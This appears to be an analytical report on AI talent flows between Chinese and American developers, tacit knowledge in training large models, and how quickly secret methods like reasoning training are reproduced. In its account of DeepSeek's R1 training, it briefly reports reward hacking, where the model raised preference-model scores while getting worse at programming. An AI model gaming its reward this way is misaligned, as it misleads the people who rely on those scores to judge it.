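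Nearly 30 of the people who left Seed reportedly joined one large Chinese company to work on infrastructure, data and similar tasks. ChinaTechNews identifies the company as Tencent. Tech Planet does not name it, but lists three former Seed staff who went to Tencent, including the infrastructure specialist Zhang Chi. Tencent is therefore the likely destination, although the figure of 30 is uncertain. A group of that size could bring over much of what ByteDance knows about running a cluster, because its members can remind one another of forgotten details.

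Other leads came to Chinese companies from American ones. Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini, took over Seed in early 2025, after ByteDance's founder spent eight months arranging the move. Yao Shunyu came to Tencent from OpenAI and since July 2026 has run the department that builds all its foundation models. According to 36Kr, recruiters now cite such cases to persuade researchers that someone who is one of hundreds at OpenAI could be in charge in China.

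Few Chinese AI researchers have left American institutions for Chinese ones, but some who did became very influential. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China, worked or studied at American institutions in 2019 and published that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. Of the ten, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot, a strong competitor to American AI companies.

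People also leave to start companies. Liu Yu, formerly a research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, had trained models on more than 4,000 chips by 2024, and 36Kr reports that so many investors wanted to back Liu's new company that most never got a meeting. Huang Wenhao's career shows that several organisations can benefit from one person's experience. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026) reports that Huang moved from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, then to the start-up 01.AI, where Huang led the training of a well-regarded open model, and in 2024 to ByteDance. Huang has now left ByteDance, possibly to found a company.

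However, most of the new Chinese companies do not try to build general models. Tech Planet reports that the number of teams building them is falling, and that founders prefer specialised fields such as AI agents, robotics and drug discovery, where they face fewer rivals. When someone leaves to start a specialised company, there may be one fewer person working on frontier models.

American developers exchange staff in much the same way, so recruiting a founder does not guarantee that they will stay long enough to build anything. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in 2026 that within a month Google had lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year and reportedly went back to OpenAI.

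### What a new hire brings

36Kr describes this competition as a way of buying recipes. A recipe is the full set of choices behind a model, such as its size, data mixture and order of training stages, and the tricks its developers found by trial and error. Published reports usually cover the choices that worked, but someone who worked on the model also remembers those that failed and can help a new employer avoid repeating them.

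Suppose a team tests 20 changes to its recipe, at 30 million yuan per experiment, and finds that only five help. A newcomer would spend 600 million yuan testing all 20. Hiring a member of the team who knows which five help would cut that to 150 million, and the 450 million saved would pay that person 20 million a year for more than 22 years. The example is invented, but the price per experiment is consistent with 36Kr's report that a full one can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million. The real saving would be smaller, because an idea that failed with one design or data set may work with another, and a careful employer would repeat some of the tests.

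36Kr gives two cases in which a hire seems to have helped. Zhou Chang, who had led the pre-training of Alibaba's models for images and other media, joined ByteDance in 2024. 36Kr credits Zhou with rapid progress that laid the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. Cheng Ye'an, who had contributed to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model, moved to Moonshot in 2026 and worked on training its K3 model to write software, one of Zhipu's strengths. Both accounts rely on people in the industry explaining a success after it happened, and such an article is unlikely to mention a hire who made no difference.

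A company may be able to learn a competitor's methods without hiring anyone. 36Kr reports that some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, and it calls interviews the most common way technical details leak. An employer that interviews ten people from a competitor and hires one can learn something from all ten. The candidates gain by showing what they know, and the competitor may never find out. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires.

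ByteDance protects itself against departures by keeping more people than it needs. An employee told 36Kr that Seed always has two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that if a competitor hired one entire team, the other could carry on. The departing team would still take its knowledge with it. Keeping two teams also leaves fewer of these scarce people for other companies to hire. If one full team needs 10 to 20 leads, two would use 20 to 40, a tenth to a fifth of York's 200.

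Some recruiters try to weaken a competitor as well as strengthen their own company. An employee of another large company told 36Kr that the company had listed the ten most important people at a competitor and approached each of them. If they refused to join, the company encouraged them to start businesses and offered to help them find investors.

### Carnegie China's count of researchers

The most careful recent count covers a much broader group than training leads. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of its Carnegie China centre, covers researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang used AI tools to cover more than 10,000 of these authors, about 40 per cent, whereas earlier editions relied on much smaller samples. They treated the country of a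 researcher's first degree as the country of origin.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |

The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses. It had a net gain of 2,145 people in the sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures appear to cover moves over whole careers, not just during 2025, because they match the difference between the share of researchers who work in each country and the share who took a first degree there (34 minus 13 per cent for the United States, and 41 minus 57 for China). Separate data from The Economist, cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, similarly show that half of the researchers presenting at the same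 conference began their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019.

Conference authors are not the same group as training leads. Most academic papers do not require a run on thousands of chips, and the people who lead such runs often work for companies that keep their methods secret. The study's rankings also suggest this difference, since Google ranked first in 2022 and Peking University ranked first in 2025. Google may have published less, or universities may have published more, but it is very unlikely that Peking University now has more people who can train a frontier model.

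The study is more useful as a measure of how many researchers companies can recruit from. If its sample is representative, about 10,500 of the conference's authors work in China, or roughly fifty for every person in York's estimate. China therefore has many capable researchers, but most of them lack experience of a large training run. To get it, they need a place on a run at a company with enough chips.

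### Individuals and teams

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews research on "learning by hiring", in which firms gain technical knowledge by recruiting engineers from employers that have it. 36Kr goes further and argues that a few dozen core staff, rather than the company, possess the technology. If so, a new method should reach a competitor within months of the first resignation.

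The opposing view is that knowledge belongs largely to the team. Microsoft AI attributes progress to a repeatable process for improving models, which it calls a "hill-climbing machine". A person who leaves such a company can describe the process but cannot take the company's software, test results or experienced colleagues. Axios similarly says that trust and institutional knowledge take time to build and suffer when staff keep leaving. DeepSeek and Moonshot fit this view, since Allen says both have kept their core staff better than the larger companies have. But success also makes people want to stay, so a stable staff may be a result of good models as much as a cause.

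On the whole, what happens after people leave supports the view that emphasises teams. ByteDance lost nearly 70 of Seed's technical staff and is still, by Tech Planet's account, one of the two main destinations for people who change companies. xAI recovered after half its founders left. Neither case is conclusive, because both companies could afford replacements and ByteDance had prepared for departures.

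Where people worked before seems to affect how much knowledge they can pass on. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track how AI staff moved among 16,000 American firms. Firms gained more knowledge from hires from organisations with small teams and few layers of management. The paper's explanation is that such places produce generalists, while someone from a large hierarchy may know only one part of the work. Very few of those firms train frontier models, but the finding suggests that a senior researcher from a small developer such as DeepSeek could be more useful to a newcomer than a specialist from a team of hundreds.

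The two views are compatible if a hire is most useful to a team that is already nearly good enough. ByteDance had the chips, engineers and data to act at once on what Zhou knew. A newcomer could hire the same person and still spend a year or more assembling those resources. Staff movement therefore helps established developers catch up with each other much more than it helps a newcomer. To get the same benefit, a newcomer would have to recruit a whole group at once, as xAI did at its founding.

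### How fast companies train new leads

A talented graduate seems to need about three to five years to become a lead. Allen describes the ideal candidate as someone who joined a leading team straight from university, has worked for that long and has taken part in a project from start to finish. An engineer who already knows large computer systems could probably learn the infrastructure side faster, perhaps in one or two full runs.

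Chinese companies are more willing than American ones to hire beginners. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that technical jobs required an average of 1.6 years of experience at Chinese developers and 5.5 at American ones. Among advertisements that state a number, the averages were 3.4 and 5.5. The figures cover all technical staff, and government pressure to recruit on campuses explains part of the difference. Still, a graduate who joins a large training run at 25 could be leading one by 30.

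The number of new leads depends on how many large runs there are to learn from. Suppose that a dozen Chinese developers each carry out two a year, and that each run gives one or two people enough experience to lead the next. That makes 24 to 48 new leads a year. If a tenth of the existing leads leave the field annually, to run companies or work on robots, then

leads next year = 0.9 × leads this year + new leads

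Starting from 200 such people, China would have about 215 to 315 after five years. If cheaper chips doubled the number of large runs, it would have about 315 to 510. All the inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that cheap compute also weakens this barrier indirectly, because more organisations can afford the runs on which people learn.

For a fixed capability level, the barrier should weaken faster than we would expect from these numbers, because the work gets easier. Weights & Biases reports that after building GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people than it had originally needed. An outsider would save less because it would lack OpenAI's software and records. But a follower aiming for an old capability level can manage with fewer and less exceptional people each year, even while frontier developers keep competing for the same few hundred.

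## Unwritten knowledge of how to train a model

Much of what an experienced training lead knows is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have gained by doing something and have not written down, or cannot fully write down. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists rely on it. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain. If training a large model is similarly hard to explain, a newcomer with plenty of chips and every published paper may still fail. If developers can write the knowledge down, it stops being a barrier once one of them does.

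### Lasers and atomic bombs

The best-known study of tacit knowledge concerns a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. But Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff who moved from places that already had a working laser, and many first attempts still failed.

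Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) with Collins gives one reason why a laser built from the circuit diagram might not work. The builder would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode so long that its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) kept the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. The experts could also be wrong about which details mattered. One laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 trying to machine electrodes to the precision its source had implied was necessary, while an American laboratory used aluminium banister rail with complete success.

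Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. Scientists told Collins they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and one of the Canadians said a published article never contains enough for a reader to repeat the work. The distinction matters for AI because someone can reveal a secret in a single conversation, but learning a skill takes time even with a willing teacher.

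Tacit knowledge can also disappear. In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, he and Graham Spinardi argue that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations, their successors would have to reinvent them, because the skills would be lost without practice even if the textbooks survived. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had also taken on purifying plutonium, and partly because the engineering was much harder than the physicists had expected.

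Mackenzie and Spinardi add in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet designers received a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 and still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. But the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, so the delay does not show how much of the difficulty came from tacit knowledge.

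There is also evidence that unwritten knowledge is a weaker barrier. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons designed one from unclassified sources. Nobody built it, however, and Los Alamos had most of its trouble with building. MacKenzie also concedes that people running later programmes can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, and that civilian nuclear work teaches some of the same skills. Both points apply to AI, where a follower knows that the capability level is within reach and its staff can practise on smaller models. Because of that practice, a ban on only the largest training runs would probably not make people forget how to do them.

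### Judgement before the run

A training team first needs to know which small experiments to trust. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. The team had tested its choices in small experiments, but it still had to restart training after 1 trillion tokens because of a bug in the code that split the model's arithmetic between chips.

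Common sense is not much help in choosing training data either. Hugging Face warns that adding scientific papers to the training text can make a small model worse, because their style is narrow. During post-training of an earlier model, the team used a data set that looked excellent, and the model answered "How are you?" with equations. Staff found this by chatting with the model, a simple check that is easily skipped.

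A developer can publish a learning rate without the judgement behind it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a peak rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ for DeepSeek's largest, 2.5 times as high. Someone copying either model exactly can use the same rate, but someone who changes the size, the amount of text in each step or the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) cannot tell from these two figures what rate to use. They can fit a rule to small runs, as the K2 Team did, but must then decide how far to trust it.

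### What goes wrong during the run

Meta's OPT-175B, from 2022, is very old by now, but it is one of the few models whose developer has published a daily logbook. According to *OPT* (2022), the run used 992 chips, and hardware failures forced engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times in two months and replace more than 100 machines. The loss also diverged, meaning that it rose instead of falling. The engineers tried a simpler optimiser, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting a scaling factor in the arithmetic got the run going again only some of the time.

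Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips with far less manual work. Software had taken over a job that engineers used to do from experience. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78 per cent of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three of the interruptions needed significant manual work, and the few loss spikes went away without intervention. Staff had intervened about once every two days on OPT, compared with about once every 18 days on Llama 3, which used sixteen times as many chips, so the rate per chip fell more than a hundredfold. The two reports may count manual work differently, but that could not explain most of such a large difference.

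Automation handles the remaining faults badly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips, in which wrong or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all of them to seven machines, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which machine held those parameters and tested it.

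Loss spikes are still a problem, though for a time developers seemed to have solved them too. DeepSeek reported that it never had to rewind the training of its V3 model in 2024, and Moonshot reported no spikes for Kimi K2 in 2025. But the spikes came back when DeepSeek trained V4, whose largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters compared with V3's 671 billion, and rewinding the run helped only temporarily.

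The DeepSeek team noticed that the spikes always came with extreme values in one part of the model, where a router sends each token to 6 of 384 small networks called experts. The routing seemed to make the extreme values worse. One fix breaks this cycle by rolling training back a short way when a spike occurs and, for a while, using a slightly older copy of the weights to choose experts. The other fix keeps certain values within limits, such as −10 to 10. DeepSeek published both fixes but says it does not fully understand why they work, much as the laser builders could not explain their own successes.

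Developers often don't fully understand why training becomes unstable. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) says the usual remedies address different possible causes without necessarily identifying the real one. It cites an earlier finding that the batches of text present at a spike did not cause another when researchers replayed them from a different saved copy of the model, so bad text cannot be the whole explanation. It also describes "time-bomb" spikes that appear only after prolonged training. Short tests don't reveal these, so people mostly learn about them when one occurs during a long run.

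### What developers write down

Newcomers can read far more about how to train a model today than they could in 2022. The *Smol* playbook covers the whole process, including the mistakes. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* reports that an earlier Hugging Face manual, about running many chips together, drew on more than 4,000 experiments. Shared software also contains a great deal of know-how. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Megatron-LM, a free program with about 93,000 lines of core code, though Hugging Face rates it as hard for beginners.

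Developers of fully open models publish more. The K2 Team released 380 copies of its six models, saved at different points in training, along with 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 collections of code, according to *K2-Horizon*. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, also published data, code and intermediate copies for Olmo 3 in 2025. An outsider can take a copy from just before something went wrong, rerun that stretch of training and try a different response, while laser builders could do nothing comparable.

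Failed experiments are the largest gap in the written record, which is part of why new hires are valuable. Tunstall says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that daily logbooks are rare. Even a complete log of what a team did may omit the options it considered and rejected.

This gap matters little to someone who copies a published recipe exactly, because they have little use for a list of ideas that failed. The list becomes valuable as soon as they change something, which most newcomers will have to do, if only because their chips or data are different.

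The other gap is experience at the largest scale. The experiments behind the Ultra-Scale manual used at most 512 chips. *LLM360 K2* (2025), another unusually open account, describes a training run on 480 chips that had hardware trouble almost every week. Meta's largest cluster has about 200 times as many chips. Companies that run such clusters sometimes publish papers about them, but they seldom release the logs and code.

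### Software and laboratory craft

There is a good argument that the laser is a poor guide to AI. Code is already written down, and it omits nothing comparable to the wire length missing from the laser diagram. Computers also record the training loss at every step, whether or not anyone thinks it important at the time.

Developers can even turn part of an engineer's feel for a run into a test. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), about a design for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes training with a deliberately high learning rate to bring out problems early. It counts a spike at step t whenever

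L_t − M_t > 0.1

where L_t is the loss at that step and M_t is the median loss over a window of 201 steps. One version of the new design had no spikes under this test. A beginner can apply the rule as well as an expert can, although it took experts to decide that this was the right thing to measure.

A training run is a physical process as well as a computation. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, because the midday heat affected the chips. When thousands of chips paused together, the data centre's demand for electricity could change by tens of megawatts. The same code does not always give the same result either, and Meta had to switch off some optimisations before it could compare machines reliably. In the interview *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the engineer Shawn Wang suggested that OpenAI's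 know-how might be specific to the data centre Microsoft had built for it. If so, a spy who had read all the company's emails might be unable to use what they learned.

Larger clusters create new problems as well. On 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes, against the 27 minutes that Meta's figure for 16,000 chips implied. Recovery also got slower. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000, so six times as many chips took twelve times as long. If T is the time between failures and R is the time the run stands still after each one, then

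productive share = (T − R) / T

The run failed about every 18 minutes and took 10 minutes to recover, so it was productive only 44 per cent of the time. The same approach had achieved 95 to 97 per cent on 32,000 chips.

Meta's solution was to divide the cluster into groups of thousands of chips, each of which trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the text. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and once repaired, the group copies the current weights from the others before rejoining. This cut the delay to about 3 minutes and raised the productive share to 80 per cent. At this size, even experts rely on judgement about small experiments. Salpekar and colleagues checked that the method did not harm the model in an experiment on just 256 chips and extrapolated from the result. They also could not repeat their largest timing tests, because these cost too much.

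Changing hardware has a similar but usually milder effect. Faulty processors caused 30 per cent of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions but only 7 per cent of those in the 32,000-chip job. Faults in the devices that connect components inside a server caused 18 per cent of the interruptions in that job, though they had been negligible in its previous version. An engineer who had learned on the old machines which faults to suspect first would often have been wrong on the new ones.

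Moving to another manufacturer's chips is a bigger change, and there is little public evidence about it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that a team fine-tuned the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model on 128 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 800 steps without a numerical failure. That is encouraging for developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips, but the run was short, and fine-tuning a finished model is far easier than pre-training one.

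### How fast the barrier erodes

The know-how for a training run of a given size seems to become widely available within about two years. Meta took roughly that long to go from restarting OPT's training by hand to letting software handle nearly all of Llama 3's failures. In 2022, dozens of people worked for a year on BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3. By late 2025, Hugging Face thought two or three people with enough compute could handle the main pre-training of a model like Llama 3. This is an informed opinion rather than a result, and Hugging Face's own recent model was far smaller than the largest Llama 3.

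The lag may now be shorter, judging by the K2 Team's models. On one test of using software tools, the largest beat GPT-5.6 Terra, a variant from OpenAI's previous generation. The model's main weakness was expert-level science. The team published how it made the model, but it had already built several earlier ones, and a group starting with the same documents would still need practice. Hugging Face calls training "learning-by-doing" and recommends building a new model every two or three months, which would give a team four to six attempts in its first year.

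A follower aiming at an old capability level may never need the know-how for the largest clusters. Suppose the first developer to reach that level used 100,000 chips. If better chips and methods then made training three times as efficient, a follower could do the same with about 33,000, close to the size at which Meta's older and simpler approach still worked well. For a competent team with money, unwritten knowledge probably adds a year or two to the lag, and less if the team can hire someone who has done the work. It is a more lasting obstacle for a developer that wants to overtake the leaders, because that developer will meet problems that nobody has written about yet.

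## How long a training method stays exclusive

A secret training method gives its owner an advantage only until competitors match it. The best-documented recent case is reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI built the first one and kept its method secret, and DeepSeek then published a method that gave similar results.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, and released an early version, o1-preview. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with about 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the gain to large-scale RL on the model's chain of thought, and showed that scores rose smoothly with more RL and with more time to think. The company did not disclose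 the algorithm, the practice tasks or how it graded attempts. It also showed users a summary instead of the model's raw reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage".

The basic idea behind o1, applying RL to chains of thought, was already public. According to the forum post *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, people had discussed it many times in 2022 and 2023. Seven months before o1, DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which described the algorithm the company would later use. OpenAI's secret was that the idea worked extremely well at scale, which had taken it a long time to find out. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, told Sequoia Capital that o1 came after years of research, much of which had failed.

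Outsiders could narrow down what OpenAI had done even from this short announcement. *o1 a technical primer*, which came out before DeepSeek published its method, sets out four possibilities. OpenAI might have trained the model on the model's own successful attempts, scored each intermediate step, guided a search through possible steps as game-playing programs do, or spliced failed and successful attempts together. The computer scientist Sasha Rush thought scoring the steps was most likely. DeepSeek succeeded by grading only the final answers to reasoning problems, and lists step-by-step scoring among its failed attempts. OpenAI may have used a different method, but a follower can use any method that works.

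DeepSeek (2024) announced a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. The two models had similar scores on two mathematics tests. DeepSeek released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with the weights and a paper about the method. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, compared with 79.2 per cent for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024.

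Other developers may have worked out a method well before they released a model that used it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies trends in AI, repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after the o1 announcement, though it did not release one until February 2025. Once DeepSeek published its R1 paper, developers no longer had to guess at the method. The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* describes a wave of attempts to replicate R1 over the next four months, and says that Meta reportedly set up special teams to study it. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI*, reported that developers found it easier to catch up with OpenAI in reasoning than in traditional language models.

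### The recipe behind R1

Although R1 is nearly two years old and recipes have changed since, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the company later expanded, is still one of the clearest accounts of how post-training works. It describes five steps:

1. DeepSeek applied RL directly to its existing base model, V3. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.
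2. Staff collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, used another model to make them readable, and trained V3 on them.
3. They applied RL again, on mathematics, programming and logic, with a small extra reward for keeping to one language.
4. The improved model answered a large set of questions several times each. Staff kept about 600,000 correct answers, added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and trained on all of them.
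5. A last round of RL also covered general requests. Here a second model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer, supplied some of the scores.

The table shows the model's AIME and AlpacaEval scores after each step. AlpacaEval gives models general requests and measures how often a judge prefers their answers.

| After step | AIME | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
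| 3 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| 4 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The second step lowered the model's mathematics score by 19 points, and the score took two more steps to recover. A team without the published table might well have concluded that the readable examples were a mistake.

The RL steps use a rule called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, a grader scores each attempt, and GRPO compares each score with the rest of the group:

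advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that the model makes eight attempts, of which two are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so

- each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73;
- each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training then makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the method limits how much each update can gain from shifting the probabilities and penalizes drifting far from an earlier copy of the model. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need practice tasks that the model solves only some of the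 time.

An older rule, proximal policy optimisation, uses a second model of about the same size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

Even this short formula leaves a developer with choices. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on how the developer defines the standard deviation. Using the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, changes the advantages in the example to +1.62 and −0.54. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A success has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one in eight attempts, but only +1 if it is one of four. A developer has to test whether that extra weight helps.

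DeepSeek puts the final training at 147,000 chip-hours, or only $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the base model, salaries and earlier experiments, which would make up most of a newcomer's costs.

### Why a demonstration shortens the search

Before o1, a company that wanted to build a reasoning model did not know whether any of the possible approaches would work. Suppose that there are n candidate approaches, that the chance that one of them works is p, and that a developer tries them in random order until it succeeds or runs out. The expected number of tries for each success is

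[p(n + 1)/2 + (1 − p)n] / p

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate methods and a 30 per cent chance that one of them works. It would need about 57 tries on average for each success, counting the searches in which all 20 fail. Once a competitor has shown that one of the 20 works, the average falls to 10.5. If the competitor's announcement also rules out all but four candidates, it falls to 2.5. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that most of the saving can come from knowing that one of the methods works, which a company cannot hide if it wants to sell the product.

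A demonstration also changes how much companies are willing to spend. Press reports and rumours about OpenAI's work on reasoning had circulated before September 2024, yet no competitor had released anything comparable. A research manager can justify a large project much more easily by pointing to a product customers already use. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did.

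The follower still has to learn a lot by experiment. DeepSeek first tried RL on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on the AIME and repeated themselves as their answers got longer. It got large gains only after moving to models with at least 32 billion parameters. Size was not the only factor, though. DeepSeek later raised another developer's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to 22 per cent on the AIME, while the standard version of that model scored 8 per cent. A follower that had tried only the wrong small model might have given up on the method.

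How well a training method works depends heavily on details such as model size and answer length. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model, limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, and raised the model's score on a test of competition mathematics from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. R1-Zero used GRPO on a model almost a hundred times as large, with answers of up to 65,536 tokens, and went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the AIME. The gains are not directly comparable because the tests differ, but a reader of *DeepSeekMath* would not have predicted R1-Zero's result.

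Graders also caused trouble. When DeepSeek trained for too long against the model that predicted people's preferences, the preference scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. In this failure, called reward hacking, the model being trained learns to give answers that score higher without being better. DeepSeek therefore used preference scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. It also lowered the setting that controls how varied the model's attempts are, because the value from the earlier round now produced incoherent text. A newcomer can copy both choices but would have to recheck them with a different base model or grader.

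### AlphaFold 2 and the length of the lag

A small academic team can also reconstruct a secret method. In late 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 easily won a competition in predicting protein shapes. Researchers led from the University of Washington knew the general outline of its design, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within about seven months they had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 per cent on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its method on the same day in July 2021 that the RoseTTAFold paper came out, so it is unknown how long the academics would have needed to close the remaining gap.

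| First result | Follower | What the follower achieved | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold | Somewhat lower accuracy | about 7 months |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview | Similar mathematics scores | 69 days |
| o1 scores, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | Similar mathematics scores | 130 days |
| o1 scores, 12 September 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | First place on a general index | 200 days |

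The last row uses Epoch AI's own index, which combines many tests. Google led narrowly on it until OpenAI retook the lead with o3 sixteen days later.

These lags are measured from public announcements, so they probably understate how long the leader had the method to itself. A company that used such a method only internally might keep it exclusive for longer, because competitors would have no product to study and no proof that the idea worked.

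No well-documented secret from 2025 or 2026 lasted longer, but this is weak evidence that lags are short, because outsiders can usually date a secret method only after its owner describes it or a competitor matches it. The table would not include a method that a leading company discovered in 2025 and still keeps secret. Such methods could explain part of the 12-point gap between the leader and the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's newer tests, although extra compute could produce the same gap.

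A company's system for judging changes to a model may stay exclusive longer than any single training method. Berhane argues in *Model Maker Moats* that algorithms spread easily, whereas a large company's system of this kind is hard to copy. Separate teams write tests for mathematics, legal advice, travel planning and so on, and a change goes into the next model only if it helps overall. This is one person's essay and offers no measurements, but it fits the R1 case, in which DeepSeek could copy the idea of a reasoning model only because it already had a good base model and a team that could tell which experiments had worked.

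### The compute behind new methods

If developers discover training methods mainly by running large experiments, then know-how is partly a product of compute, and newcomers with cheap chips could repeat the work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers a way to test this. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

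| Innovation | Year | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central calculation | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, for choosing a model's size | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ |

The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips. Barnett calculates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations studied with only the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight modern H100 chips.

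The 36 entries, which cover the successful experiments behind two leading open models of 2024, total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than 40 per cent of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates R1 took, including its base model. This suggests that past compute accounts for very little of the published know-how. Most of its value came from researchers having the right idea and recognising that it worked.

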